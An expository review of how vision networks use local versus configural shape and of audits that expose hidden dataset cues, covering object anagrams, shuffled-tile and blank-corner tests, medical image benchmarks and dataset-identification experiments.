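If CutMix is responsible, modern training may have made the ResNet-50 better at using small fragments. It would then rely less on medium-sized parts because it could get more evidence from what remains inside a tile, and calling that change "less reliance on local shape" would be misleading.

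### People and scrambled outlines

People are much worse at recognising scrambled objects when colour, texture and internal detail are missing. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) rearranged the parts of six black silhouettes, including a camel, a hammer and a violin, while keeping most of the local edges. Ten students saw these among 24 intact silhouettes and wrote down what each showed.

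After one second of viewing, the students named 23% of the scrambled silhouettes and 97% of the intact ones. With unlimited time, they named 37% of the scrambled ones, though some of this improvement may have come from having already seen the same silhouettes in the one-second test. Recognition still fell far more than it did with shuffled photographs, partly because naming an object freely is harder than choosing from 16 categories.

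VGG-19 included the correct label among its five highest-scoring classes for five of the six scrambled silhouettes. For the sixth, a shirt, its top five included "sweatshirt". The comparison with the students is uneven, because each student gave only one answer and the researchers had chosen silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised when intact.

In the reverse test, the researchers added a sawtooth edge to the same six silhouettes, which changed the local contours but kept the overall outline. People recognised the objects easily, but VGG-19 no longer classified them correctly. Some of its mistakes on other silhouettes also suggest that it relies on local contours. It classified a bear drawn mostly with straight lines as a warplane, a stretcher or a studio couch, which have straight edges but outlines very different from a bear's.

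Baker and colleagues' evidence is too limited to support their conclusion that convolutional networks have no access to global shape. VGG-19 gave the correct label 2.26 times as much probability on average when the silhouettes were intact as when their parts were rearranged, so the rearrangement did affect it. Six pictures also can't establish what all convolutional networks can do.

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, tested this idea on a larger set of animal silhouettes. They cut each silhouette horizontally, flipped one half and reattached it. This preserved most local features but changed their configuration, meaning the positions of the parts relative to one another. People recognised fewer of the altered animals, but the networks' performance was not affected in the same way. Doshi and colleagues point out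 that the method does not work on symmetrical shapes, since flipping one half can leave the shape unchanged.

Brain recordings suggest that people process local features partly separately from configuration. In *Investigating Local and Configural Shape Processing with Steady State Visual Evoked Potentials*, Samet (2025) altered each independently. Changes in local shape affected a brief response at the back of the head, while those in configuration affected a more sustained response over the right temporal cortex.

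### Two animals from the same tiles

A network can pass a shuffle test without using the arrangement of the image's pieces. In the object anagrams of Doshi and colleagues, the same 16 tiles form two different animals, so a network must use the arrangement to tell them apart.

The researchers made each pair of pictures with a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step to match a text description. For a wolf and an elephant, the method combines two estimates of the noise at each step:

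*ε* = *ε*(*z*, wolf) + Π⁻¹[*ε*(Π(*z*), elephant)]

Here *z* is the unfinished picture, Π rearranges its tiles, and Π⁻¹ puts them back. The model estimates what to remove to make *z* look more like a wolf, and what to remove to make the rearranged copy look more like an elephant. Removing the combined estimate from *z* makes the same tiles look more like a wolf in one arrangement and more like an elephant in the other.

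The main set has 72 pairs made from nine animals, all drawn in black paint on a grey background. The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a network recognises both pictures:

configural score = (pairs with both animals correct) / (all pairs)

Guessing independently on each picture would give a configural score of 1/9 × 1/9, or 1.2%. A network that uses only the unordered tiles has to give both pictures the same answer, so it can classify half of the pictures correctly and still score zero.

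| Model | Trained on | Configural score |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images and text | 77.8% |
| SigLIP B/16 | Images and text | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 with rotary positions | Labelled images | 51.4% |
| Standard ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | 16.7% |
| BagNet-33 | Labelled images | 5.5% |

Doshi and colleagues showed people each picture for 750 milliseconds, followed by half a second of noise, and asked them to choose among nine icons. The best models came close to human performance. The small number of pairs does not seem to have distorted the ranking of the models. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, the new scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the original ones.

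A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the network may fail to recognise animals in this style of painting. The researchers argue against this explanation because even low-scoring models could recognise single pictures from the set.

A network might also succeed by using small details where two tiles meet. BagNets can use only small patches, so they provide a check on this. BagNet-33 recognised both pictures in four of the 72 pairs, which guessing would match or beat only about 1% of the time. The junctions may therefore contain a little information, but far too little to explain a score of 78%.

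The BagNet result does not show that high-scoring models use the whole outline, because a network might recognise the animal from a few combinations of features in adjacent tiles. The tiles are 64 pixels wide, so a region of about 80 pixels could include an ear in one tile and an eye in the next.

### Training and position encoding

Doshi and colleagues attribute high scores mainly to training that requires agreement between a part of a picture and the whole. DINOv2, for example, trains a network given small crops to match the output of another network given larger crops. Matching images to captions may have a similar effect, because the caption describes the whole scene. But the highest-scoring models also learned from far larger collections than standard ImageNet, so the training method may not be the only reason for their scores.

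The way a transformer encodes position matters too. The standard method adds a position embedding to each patch, while rotary encoding changes the queries and keys so that the match between two patches depends on the displacement between them. Among transformers trained on class labels, the configural score was 23.6% with standard embeddings and 51.4% with rotary encoding. A version that combined a mixed form of rotary encoding with standard embeddings reached 52.8%. These comparisons isolate the effect of position encoding only if the training was otherwise the same.

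A later summary of this work, *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), says that vision transformers trained on labels fail the anagram test. This is too general, because it doesn't hold for the rotary versions.

### Disrupting long-range attention

To find out how DINOv2 recognises the animals, Doshi and colleagues restricted its self-attention without retraining the model. In one layer at a time, they let each patch receive information only from patches within one or two steps, counted horizontally and vertically. In the opposite condition, each patch received information only from patches farther away. The class token could still use all patches.

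Limiting attention to nearby patches greatly reduced the configural score, especially when the limit was applied in the middle layers. Limiting it to distant patches had little or no effect. The standard ViT-B/16, which already had a low score, depended less on distant patches. The researchers conclude that recognising the arrangement requires exchanging information over long distances.

However, the first restriction blocks about 95% of the patches, while the second blocks about 5%. DINOv2 divides the picture into 256 patches, and at most 13 of these lie within two steps of any patch, counting the patch itself. Some of the difference in the restrictions' effects may therefore come from how many patches they block rather than how far away those patches are. Letting each patch attend to only 13 randomly chosen patches would test this.

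Another experiment compared the networks' internal vectors for different pairs of pictures. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a wolf and an elephant made from the same tiles had more similar vectors than two wolves made from different tiles. In later layers, the two wolves were more similar, and sharing tiles eventually made no difference. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same tiles remained the most similar through the last layer. This experiment, which did not block any part of the network, also suggests that EVA-CLIP combines the tiles into a representation of the whole animal.

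### Why shape bias is a poor substitute

The configural score is only moderately correlated with shape bias. Stronger adversarial training increased shape bias but left the configural score unchanged. In the 2019 experiments, adversarial training also made networks lose more accuracy on shuffled tiles. If they lost accuracy because they relied more on the whole arrangement, adversarial training should probably have raised the configural score too. The experiments used different networks and datasets, so this comparison is only suggestive.

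Tests with shapes hidden in scenes support the same conclusion. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested networks on pictures in which the elements of a natural scene together form an abstract shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified 8.7% of the shapes. One trained on stylised images identified only 14.3%, although such training usually produces a high shape bias.

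The same researchers trained another ResNet-50 on images whose sharpness, contrast and colour started low and gradually increased, imitating how human vision develops. It identified 36.2% of the hidden shapes. This network also had a shape bias close to that of people, so the two can improve together. However, a high shape bias alone does not guarantee that a network can recognise a shape from its arrangement.

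### Why one model can pass both tests

A model can recognise shuffled photographs and still be sensitive to arrangement, because it can use both kinds of evidence. Suppose a network adds up points for each animal, some from the content of the tiles and some from how they are arranged. In this invented example, it passes both tests:

| Picture | Points from tiles | Points from arrangement | Answer |
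|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a wolf | Wolf 4, elephant 1 | Wolf 2 | Wolf |
| Same photograph, shuffled | Wolf 4, elephant 1 | None | Wolf |
| Anagram arranged as a wolf | Wolf 2, elephant 2 | Wolf 2 | Wolf |
| Anagram arranged as an elephant | Wolf 2, elephant 2 | Elephant 2 | Elephant |

Shuffling the photograph removes the evidence from the arrangement of the tiles, but the tiles themselves are still evidence of a wolf. In the anagrams, the tiles fit both animals equally well, so only their arrangement distinguishes the two. A network that used only the tiles would therefore pass the shuffle test and fail the anagrams, while one that used only the arrangement would do the reverse.

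People recognised most photographs with 36 shuffled tiles and also did well on the anagrams. Models trained with text seem able to do both too. CLIP kept 75.8% of its accuracy on 36 tiles, and the closely related SigLIP and EVA-CLIP had configural scores of 77.8%. The ResNet-50 with basic training did poorly on the shuffled photographs, and a standard ResNet-50 did poorly on the anagrams. ResNet-50's large loss under shuffling is therefore weak evidence that it uses the whole arrangement. The loss fits better with a dependence on medium-sized parts that the grid cuts up.

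A more direct test would be to show one model the tiles of an anagram in a third order that forms no animal. The model's classification would indicate which animal the tiles suggest by themselves. If it classified the meaningless order as a wolf but the same tiles as an elephant when they formed one, the arrangement would have outweighed the local evidence.

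## Training on scrambled or blanked images to audit a benchmark

Researchers can test the benchmark itself, as well as testing a network with tiles, textures and anagrams. They remove the part of every image that should determine the label, train a new network on what remains, and test it on images altered in the same way. If that network beats chance, something other than the intended content predicts the label, so a high score on the intact images is weaker evidence that a network has learned the task.

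Dhar and Shamir (2021), in *Evaluation of the benchmark datasets for testing the efficacy*, ran this audit by training convolutional networks on 20 × 20 pixel squares from apparently blank parts of the background, such as a corner. Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024), in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*, report two of the results. On Yale Faces B, a set of portraits, the networks identified the person from the corner alone 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.57% for guessing among 28 people. On Kvasir, a set of endoscopy images in eight classes, accuracy was 30.75%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. If the networks guessed whenever they had no usable cue, they recognised about 87% of the Yale corners and 21% of the Kvasir corners.

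A face does not affect the wall behind it, so if a network can identify the person from a corner of the image, that corner probably contains information about how the photographer took the picture. Networks trained on the whole portraits may or may not use this information, and their accuracy on this collection is not enough to tell whether they do.

### Blank backgrounds in older benchmarks

This kind of audit is older than deep learning. Shamir (2008), in *Evaluation of Face Datasets as Tools for Assessing the Performance*, cropped a region without face or hair from every picture in six portrait collections. A program then measured 2,633 numerical features of each region, weighted them by how well they separated the people, and looked for the most similar training pictures. The scores are averages over 50 random splits into training and test pictures.

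| Collection | People | Region kept | Guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAFFE | 10 | Blank background | 10% | 94% |
| Yale B | 10 | Background with objects, the same for everyone | 10% | 99% |
| Indian faces, women | 22 | Blank background | 4.5% | 73% |
| Indian faces, men | 39 | Blank background | 2.6% | 58% |
| Colour FERET | 994 | Background, visibly different for some people | 0.1% | 13.5% |
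| ORL | 40 | Corner, often with some clothing | 2.5% | 78.8% |
| Essex | 100 | Background, deliberately different for each person | 1% | 97% |

The ORL and Essex scores are easy to explain because clothing or a chosen backdrop can identify a person. The JAFFE score is more worrying because the image regions look blank.

A likely cause is that photographers often take all the pictures of one person in a single session. A random split then puts pictures from the same session in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can match the session instead of the face. Model and Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, suggest that a slightly darker room or a warmer camera sensor could make a session recognisable. If two photographers focus differently and each photographs different classes, a classifier could also use the difference in focus to tell those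 classes apart.

Shamir proposed correcting a face-recognition score for this effect:

*P* = *C* − (*B* − 1/*N*)

Here *C* is the accuracy on the faces, *B* is the accuracy on the background and *N* is the number of people. On JAFFE, a program that recognised every face would get 100% − (94% − 10%) = 16%. The formula assumes the program used the background in every picture where it would have been enough, so *P* is closer to a lower limit than to the program's real accuracy. Testing the program on pictures of the same people from another day would give a better estimate, and Shamir also recommends taking each picture on a different day.

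Model and Shamir extended the audit to nine collections of objects and scenes. Their most striking result was for COIL-20, a set of 20 objects photographed from all sides on a turntable. Classification from squares of 20 × 20 pixels was 81.1% accurate, compared with 5% for guessing. Model and Shamir took these squares from the centre of the picture, where the object is, although Erukude and colleagues cite COIL-20 as a case where accuracy was high with the object absent from the test image. With only 20 objects to choose from, a small piece of an object's surface can be legitimate evidence, even if a person could not name the object from that piece.

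The paper reports a true background test on NEC Animals, which has 60 objects in front of a standard backdrop. Squares from the bottom right corner, which contained no part of the object, gave 33.7% accuracy, compared with 1.7% for guessing. The paper also lists 33.7% for squares from the centre, which may be a coincidence or the same result entered twice. Larger corner squares of 200 × 200 pixels gave 45.5%, so the evidence for a background cue does not depend on the 33.7% figure.

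Model and Shamir tested whether the cue in collections gathered from many sources carried over to another collection. A classifier trained to tell cars from animals using the small squares scored between 62.7% and 72.6% when the training and test squares came from the same collection, and between 48.4% and 52.1%, about the same as guessing, when they came from different collections. The squares evidently held cues specific to each collection. The test sets were small, with 8 to 24 squares in each of 20 runs, so the experiment could have missed a weak cue that carried over. It also left out COIL-20 and NEC Animals, the kind of controlled collection where the small squares had worked best.

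Model and Shamir recommend photographing the classes in random order, taking one image of each class at a time, so that no session contains only one class. They also suggest taking the training and test pictures in separate sessions. Either measure would work better than cropping out the background afterwards, because changes in lighting or the sensor also affect the object's pixels.

### A scrambling study of six datasets

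Many photographs have no blank corner, so Erukude cut whole images into tiles of 1, 16 or 32 pixels per side, shuffled the tiles, and trained VGG-16 networks on the shuffled images. One-pixel tiles amount to a pixel shuffle. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Test images | Intact | 1-pixel tiles | 16-pixel tiles | 32-pixel tiles | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 1,904 | 59 | 10 | 28.4 | 30.3 | 10 |
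| Natural Images | 709 | 85 | 40.5 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 14.3 |
| CT scans | 224 | 70 | 38 | 44 | 42 | 25 |
| COIL-20 | 140 | 100 | 20 | 13 | 10 | 5 |
| Yale Faces | 90 | 70 | 18.8 | 9 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Caltech 20 | 368 | 36.6 | 11.6 | 14.1 | 8.1 | 5 |

Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and Caltech 20 contains the first 20 categories of Caltech-256. Yale Faces contains images of 15 people and is a different collection from Yale Faces B. The CT scans show lungs that are healthy or have one of three infections.

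Erukude concludes that the networks did much better than guessing on all datasets and tile sizes, and that nearly all the datasets contain some bias. If the test images are independent and the classes equally frequent, 16 of the 18 scores on shuffled images are significantly above chance in a binomial test at the 5% level. After a Bonferroni correction, 13 remain significant.

On COIL-20 with one-pixel tiles, the network classified 28 of 140 images correctly, where guessing would average 7. If the images were independent, the probability of guessing at least 28 correctly would be below one in a billion. They are not independent, because there are seven views of each object. But even if each object counted as a single answer, the probability of guessing at least 4 of 20 correctly would be only 1.6%.

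One of the two exceptions is Yale Faces with 16-pixel tiles, where the 9% score discussed earlier is only about two correct answers more than guessing would give. With 32-pixel tiles the network got 12 right, which has a 1.6% probability by chance in a single test but is not significant after the correction.

The other exception is Imagenette with one-pixel tiles, where the score is exactly at chance (10%). Erukude regards this as the expected result for scrambled images, but it may be due to a failed training run. A pixel shuffle preserves colour, which could help a classifier identify some Imagenette classes. Parachutes, for example, often appear against a blue sky. Training a classifier on colour histograms would show whether 10% is really the limit.

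Unequal class sizes could explain some of the other scores. Caltech 20 averages 127 images per category, while the whole of Caltech-256 averages about 100 by Erukude's count, so the categories cannot all be the same size. A network that always predicted a category with 30 of the 368 test images would score 8.1%, the same as the network trained on 32-pixel tiles. For the CT scans, Erukude gives only the total number of images, so 25% may be too low a baseline there too.

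On COIL-20, the number of correct answers also fell unexpectedly, from 28 to 18 and then 14, as the tiles grew. Larger tiles cannot contain less information, since a classifier could still count the pixels of each brightness. The decline must therefore come from how well the network learned, perhaps because it memorised details of the 1,160 training images.

Erukude ranks COIL-20 and Yale Faces as the most biased because their scores with one-pixel tiles were the largest multiples of chance. That measure can reach higher values on datasets with more classes, since a perfect score is 20 times chance with 20 classes but only 7 times chance with seven. If the networks guessed whenever they had no cue, they recognised 31% of the shuffled Natural Images, 16% of COIL-20 and 13% of Yale Faces. On that assumption, the recognition rate was higher for Natural Images, whose photographs come from varied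 sources, than for either controlled collection.

Erukude also trained networks on only the top left 20 × 20 pixels of each image. All six scores were above chance, including 27.8% on COIL-20 and 17% on Imagenette. The COIL-20 score is puzzling because Model and Shamir say the dataset's background was removed, and a corner that is completely black in every image cannot help identify the object. Some objects may reach into the corner, or a later step such as file compression may have left traces there.

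### Copies and neighbouring views

Near-copies shared between the training and test sets could also raise accuracy. Yale Faces includes the mirrored and upside-down copies mentioned earlier. Erukude divided the images into 315 for training, 90 for validation and 90 for testing, but does not report keeping the three versions of each photograph together. With a random split, about 87% of the test images would have at least one other version of the same photograph in the training set.

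A flip moves pixels without changing their values, so it leaves the colour histogram unchanged. After a pixel shuffle, the original and its mirror image are two random arrangements of the same pixels. A classifier could then recognise the photograph from its histogram and output the person's memorised name, without learning anything that applies to a new picture of that person.

A classifier that compared histograms exactly would have identified most of the test images this way. VGG-16 got only 17 of 90 right, so it made little use of any copies. The copies could still account for much of the difference between 17 and the 6 expected from guessing. If they leave only 30 independent answers, the threshold for significance is 16.7%, so 18.8% would still be significant but the 13.3% for 32-pixel tiles would not.

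COIL-20 has a similar problem. Its makers photographed each object from 72 angles, five degrees apart, and about 58 of these views were in the training set. In a random split, about 97% of the test views would have a training view five degrees away. The perfect score on intact images may therefore reflect little more than matching almost identical pictures.

Splitting by photograph instead of by image would solve the problem for the faces. For the turntable objects, a researcher could hold out a continuous range of angles, such as a quarter turn, so that only views near the edges of that range have close neighbours in the training set. Neither change would remove traces of the photographic session, because all the pictures of one person or object might still come from a single session.

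### When the surviving cue belongs to the object

A classifier can score above chance on scrambled images by using real properties of the objects, such as brightness and size, rather than a hidden bias in the dataset. COIL-20's images are greyscale, and shuffling their pixels preserves the number of pixels at each brightness. A white cup differs in brightness from a dark wooden block, and on a black background the number of bright pixels also depends on how much of the frame the object fills. Brightness and size are unlikely, though, to identify an object among thousands of others.

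The same applies to colour in Natural Images, whose seven classes include flowers, airplanes and cats. Bright pinks and yellows are reasonable evidence for a flower. Blue is evidence for an airplane only because of the sky around it, so it is context, like the grass in the pictures of cows. Neither cue depends on a fault in how the researchers collected the pictures.

Unlike a property of the object, a trace of the camera or session would disappear if someone photographed the same object again elsewhere. Shuffling the pixels cannot distinguish a dark object from one photographed in a slightly darker room. If each object was photographed in only one session, no analysis of accuracy on that collection alone can fully separate the object's properties from those of the session. Researchers need a second session in which the object's properties stay the same and the recording conditions change.

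Blank corners are better evidence for an artefact because they exclude the object. They can still contain context, such as sky or grass in Imagenette. The object can also affect its background indirectly. A camera with automatic exposure may darken the whole picture when the object is white, so even a plain backdrop would carry some information about the object.

### Fourier, wavelet and median-filter tests

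Erukude and colleagues proposed another audit for images without a blank area. They transformed whole images before training to distinguish useful context from artefacts of how the photographers took the pictures, expecting the transforms to affect the two differently.

Each point in a Fourier transform corresponds to one frequency across the whole picture, so neighbouring points no longer represent neighbouring parts of the scene. Accuracy fell on all six datasets, and the researchers concluded that this transform does not help separate the two kinds of evidence. Convolutional networks are poorly suited to such input anyway.

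A wavelet transform preserves information about position. In its simplest form, the Haar wavelet, it takes each block of four pixels, with *a* and *b* above *c* and *d*, and calculates:

- overall brightness: (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)/2
- difference between left and right: (*a* − *b* + *c* − *d*)/2
- difference between top and bottom: (*a* + *b* − *c* − *d*)/2
- diagonal difference: (*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*)/2

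The transform turns the pixel values 100, 102, 101 and 103 into 203, −2, −1 and 0. This separates the small differences, which may include sensor noise, from the much larger brightness value. The four results contain the same information as the four pixels, so the transform can make a faint signal easier to learn but cannot create one.

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, here 5 × 5 pixels. This removes isolated specks and fine noise while keeping strong edges. The table gives accuracy on whole images, in percent.

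| Dataset | Original | Fourier | Haar wavelet | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 59 | 38 | 50 | 55 |
| Natural Images | 85 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 81.6 |
| CT scans | 70 | 54 | 69 | 69 |
| COIL-20 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Yale Faces | 70 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Caltech 20 | 36.6 | 30 | 35 | 39 |

The wavelet and median filter lowered accuracy on the two collections of varied photographs, but accuracy on the three controlled collections stayed about the same or rose. Erukude and colleagues therefore propose that if accuracy does not fall after such a transform, the network may have used artefacts.

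The drops in accuracy on the photographs are too large to be chance. With the wavelet, accuracy on Imagenette's 1,904 test images fell by nine percentage points, more than five times the standard error of the difference. The rule also requires good evidence from the controlled collections, but their test sets are small. Accuracy on COIL-20 was already 100%, so it could not rise, and accuracy on the CT scans fell by one point, or about two images.

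Yale Faces is the only controlled collection where accuracy on whole images rose. The increase from 70% to 80% amounts to nine of 90 images. If the two results were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 6.4 points, so a ten-point increase could easily be chance. Duplicate photographs among the test images would make the increase even less certain. The rise on Caltech 20 after the median filter, from 36.6% to 39%, also amounts to about nine images.

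Loss of colour could also explain the pattern. COIL-20 images are grey, and CT scans have no natural colour. Erukude converted all images to grey before the Fourier transform. If the wavelet step also removed colour, the photographs would have lost a useful cue, while the grey collections would have changed very little. Running the networks on grey but otherwise intact photographs would test this.

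The researchers also applied a Haar wavelet transform to the 20 × 20 corners. Accuracy rose from 44% to 56% on the CT scans and from 27.8% to 31.4% on COIL-20, but fell from 17.7% to 16% on Yale Faces. The CT result is the best evidence for their idea, since it reflects about 27 more correct answers out of 224. Applying a median filter before the wavelet lowered CT accuracy to 33.4%, which would make sense if the corners contained fine noise that differs between classes. But the median filter alone lowered it only to 42%, and the wavelet did not raise accuracy on the whole scans.

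The CT scan results also varied in ways that the transforms do not explain. Whole scans scored 54% after a Fourier transform, but 71.4% when a median filter came first. The filter removes detail, so it cannot have added information about the disease or the scanner. It may have made the images easier to learn from, or the networks may have trained better in one run than the other. Repeating each run several times would show how much scores vary by chance, which matters because the proposed rule depends on differences smaller than this one.

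### Medical images without the diagnostic region

Hidden cues matter more in medicine, where a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient. Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026) audited 13 widely used cancer datasets in *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis of Cancer*. They cut 20 × 20 pixel squares from the centre and four corners of each image, and trained four kinds of convolutional network to detect cancer from these squares alone. Accuracy reached 93% for some squares, which the researchers compare with a chance level of 50%. They conclude that hidden cues affect all the types of cancer and imaging they tested.

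Unequal class sizes explain much of this result. On the skin-lesion dataset DermaMNIST, all four kinds of network scored 93.42% on every corner. Sixteen separately trained networks would be unlikely to agree to two decimal places unless they all gave every image the same label. VGG-16 also scored about 80.5% on every square from ISIC-2017, another skin dataset, and about 73.08% on every corner of the ultrasound dataset BreastMNIST. These scores should be compared with the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

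Okonoda and colleagues also repeated some tests with equal numbers of images in each class, which should have solved the problem. But their results for PathMNIST, a collection of stained tissue images, suggest that the classes were still unequal in the test images. On three of the corners, Inception v3 had a recall of 100%, meaning it found every positive image, and a precision of 81.36%, meaning that share of its positive answers was right. (The column headings appear to be in the wrong order, but only one order fits the numbers.) Its accuracy was also 81.36%, so it had called every image positive. With equal classes, that would have given an accuracy of 50%.

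The class sizes in a test set can be worked out from such figures even when the researchers do not give them. Let *a* be accuracy, *r* recall, *p* precision and *π* the share of images with cancer. A network's errors are the cancers it misses plus its false alarms:

1 − *a* = *π*(1 − *r*) + *πr*(1/*p* − 1)

On whole images from ISIC-2018, another skin collection, DenseNet-121 had 85.8% accuracy, 85.6% recall and 78.8% precision. These figures imply that about 38% of the images show cancer (*π*), so answering "no cancer" every time would score about 62%. The networks trained on corners scored barely more than that, between 62.6% and 63.7%, and found only 3% to 8% of the cancers.

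The BreastMNIST results for classes of equal size are unusable as printed. They match the ISIC-2018 results to four decimal places, but the same numbers are listed under different parts of the image. For DenseNet-121, the table lists 61.2% for whole ultrasound images and 85.8% for their bottom left corners, probably because of an error in preparing the table.

Some of the squares contain usable information. On BreakHis, a collection of microscope images of breast tissue, VGG-16 found 99.8% of the cancers from one corner of each image at the lowest magnification. By the same calculation, it recognised only about 10% of the images without cancer. It therefore averaged about 55% over the two classes, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. That may be a real signal, but it is much weaker than one would expect from the overall accuracy of 72%.

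In tissue images, such a signal is not necessarily an artefact. Cancer can change the colour and texture of tissue across the whole image, so a corner may contain part of the evidence a pathologist would use. In another collection of breast tissue, all the networks reached at least about 85% on the small squares and over 89% on the whole images. Okonoda and colleagues acknowledge that these squares show tissue but argue that they contain too little for a diagnosis. A network might still get useful evidence from their colour and texture. The centre squares of lung scans and skin photographs have a similar problem because they can include part of the nodule or lesion.

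Chest X-rays allow a cleaner test, since their corners can lie entirely outside the body. Shamir (2023), in *Systematic biases in machine learning and their impact on astronomy research*, describes an audit of a network that appeared to detect COVID-19. A network trained only on the top right corner of each X-ray was almost as accurate as one trained on the whole image. A region that contains no part of the patient cannot show signs of the disease, so the corners must have differed for another reason, such as the equipment or the source of the images. Unequal class sizes could again raise both scores, and comparing the accuracy within each class would show whether they did.

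Heat maps can help researchers find the cue. Erukude and colleagues describe a study by Majeed and others, who tested 12 established networks on COVID-19 X-rays and mapped the regions that contributed most to each answer. The maps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, sometimes outside the body, and several overlapped lettering on the film. Heat maps are approximate, so a highlighted letter is only a possible cue. To test it, researchers could cover the lettering on every X-ray and retrain the network. A clear drop in accuracy would suggest that the lettering had helped predict the diagnosis.

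## Recognising which dataset a shuffled image came from

Shamir and Erukude looked for traces of a photographic session that happened to predict what an image showed. In dataset classification, a network instead has to name the collection that a single image came from. Accuracy above chance shows that the collections differ, but the difference may lie in what people photographed, how they photographed it, or how a computer later processed the files.

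### From 12 datasets to three

*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) introduced the task as a game called "Name That Dataset". Torralba and Efros trained a linear classifier on standard numerical features of 1,000 images from each of 12 collections. The best version identified the right collection for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing.

Some of these collections focused on street scenes and others on single objects, which made them easier to tell apart. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five collections. Accuracy was still 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. The cars also differed between collections. Caltech-101 mostly showed them from the side, for example, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

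Such differences also affected ordinary recognition. Classifiers trained to find pictures of cars had an average precision of 53.4% on their own collection and 27.5% on the others. (Average precision is high when a classifier ranks the pictures with cars above the rest.)

Researchers later built much larger and more varied image datasets from the web. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, tested whether a network could still tell such datasets apart. They used YFCC, which contains photographs from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which contain captioned images from across the web. After training on a million images from each, a small modern convolutional network called ConvNeXt-Tiny correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing.

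Liu and He then tried all 20 ways of choosing three datasets from a set of six. Accuracy ranged from 62.8%, for CC, DataComp and LAION, to 92.7%. DataComp and LAION are hard to tell apart, probably because both draw on the same web crawl and select images in a similar way.

People found the task difficult. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4% on YFCC, CC and DataComp, even with unlimited time to browse labelled examples. A network with only 7,000 weights, compared with 27 million in ConvNeXt-Tiny, scored 72.4%.

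### A control with nothing to find

As a control, Liu and He drew three sets of images at random from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. Without augmentation, the network memorised which set each training image belonged to when there were up to 10,000 images per set, but not when there were 100,000. On new images it scored about 33%, even when it had memorised all the training images.

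The 84.7% therefore reflects a real difference between the collections. Liu and He also found that accuracy on the real collections rose with more training data, from 72.4% with 10,000 images each to 80.1% with 100,000. They suggest that the network learns patterns in the content of the images. But if one collection's files were more heavily compressed than another's, the network could also use that difference to classify new images, and might learn it better from more examples. The control cannot separate the two explanations because the three YFCC sets have the same mix of content and file traces.

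### What each shuffle removes

To identify how the datasets differ, Zeng and colleagues trained a new ConvNeXt-Tiny for each alteration. They trained it on three million altered images from YFCC, CC and DataComp, then tested it on new images altered in the same way. Their score on intact images is slightly lower than Liu and He's because they trained for only 23% as long.

| Images used for training and testing | Accuracy | Chance-corrected accuracy |
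|---|---|---|
| Intact | 82.0% | 100% |
| 16-pixel tiles, fixed order | 81.2% | 98% |
| 16-pixel tiles, random order | 80.1% | 96% |
| Shuffled pixels, fixed order | 58.5% | 52% |
| Shuffled pixels, random order | 52.2% | 39% |
| Average colour only | 48.5% | 31% |

In the last row, every image is a single colour. The network can still do better than guessing because YFCC photographs are darker on average than the other images. CC and DataComp have similar average colours, and the network often confuses them.

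Randomly shuffling an image's pixels preserves the number of pixels of each colour as well as the average colour. ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 52.2% on shuffled images, only 3.7 points higher than on average colours alone. A ResNet-34 gained 12.8 points from the same added information, rising from 48.0% to 60.8%, so ConvNeXt-Tiny's score understates how well colour counts can identify an image's dataset.

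The largest gain in the table, about 28 points, is from randomly shuffled pixels to randomly shuffled tiles. For ResNet-34, the same gain is about 18 points. A 16-pixel tile preserves edges, texture and very small object parts, any of which could explain the gain. It also preserves sharpness and some traces of compression, so the gain does not show that the network recognised anything in the scene.

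Restoring the tiles to their original places added only about two more points, so layout is evidently almost unnecessary for this task. Because these networks were trained on shuffled images, the seams between tiles should have done less harm than in tests of networks trained on intact images.

### Why a fixed order leaves more to learn

Suppose a product photograph has a white border, and a photograph of a snowy field has the same number of white pixels at the bottom. If each image's pixels are shuffled in a different random order, a network can only learn that both images contain many white pixels. If every image is shuffled in the same order, the border pixels always land in the same scattered places, so a network could learn to check whether those places are white.

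Zeng and colleagues cropped each training image at random before shuffling it. Each position in the shuffled image therefore matched a fixed position in the crop rather than in the original photograph, which made position a less precise cue.

A fixed order preserves at least as much information as random orders, because a network can ignore position. But ResNet-34 scored slightly lower with the fixed order (59.5%) than with random orders (60.8%), so the advantage of a fixed order depends on whether the network learns to use it. With 16-pixel tiles, the gap between fixed and random orders for ConvNeXt-Tiny was only 1.1 points, since the content of the tiles was already enough for nearly full accuracy.

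### Contours, captions and filtered images

Zeng and colleagues also made versions of the images that keep the layout but remove most of the texture or colour. They used other networks to trace the outlines of objects, estimate how far each pixel is from the camera, and colour each pixel by the type of object it belongs to. For the captions, they trained a language model instead of an image classifier.

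| What remained of the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine detail only, in grey | 79.2% |
| Image rebuilt by an autoencoder | 77.4% |
| Object contours | 73.2% |
| Depth map | 73.1% |
| Edges from sharp changes in brightness | 71.0% |
| Coarse structure only, in grey | 70.4% |
| Map of object types | 69.8% |
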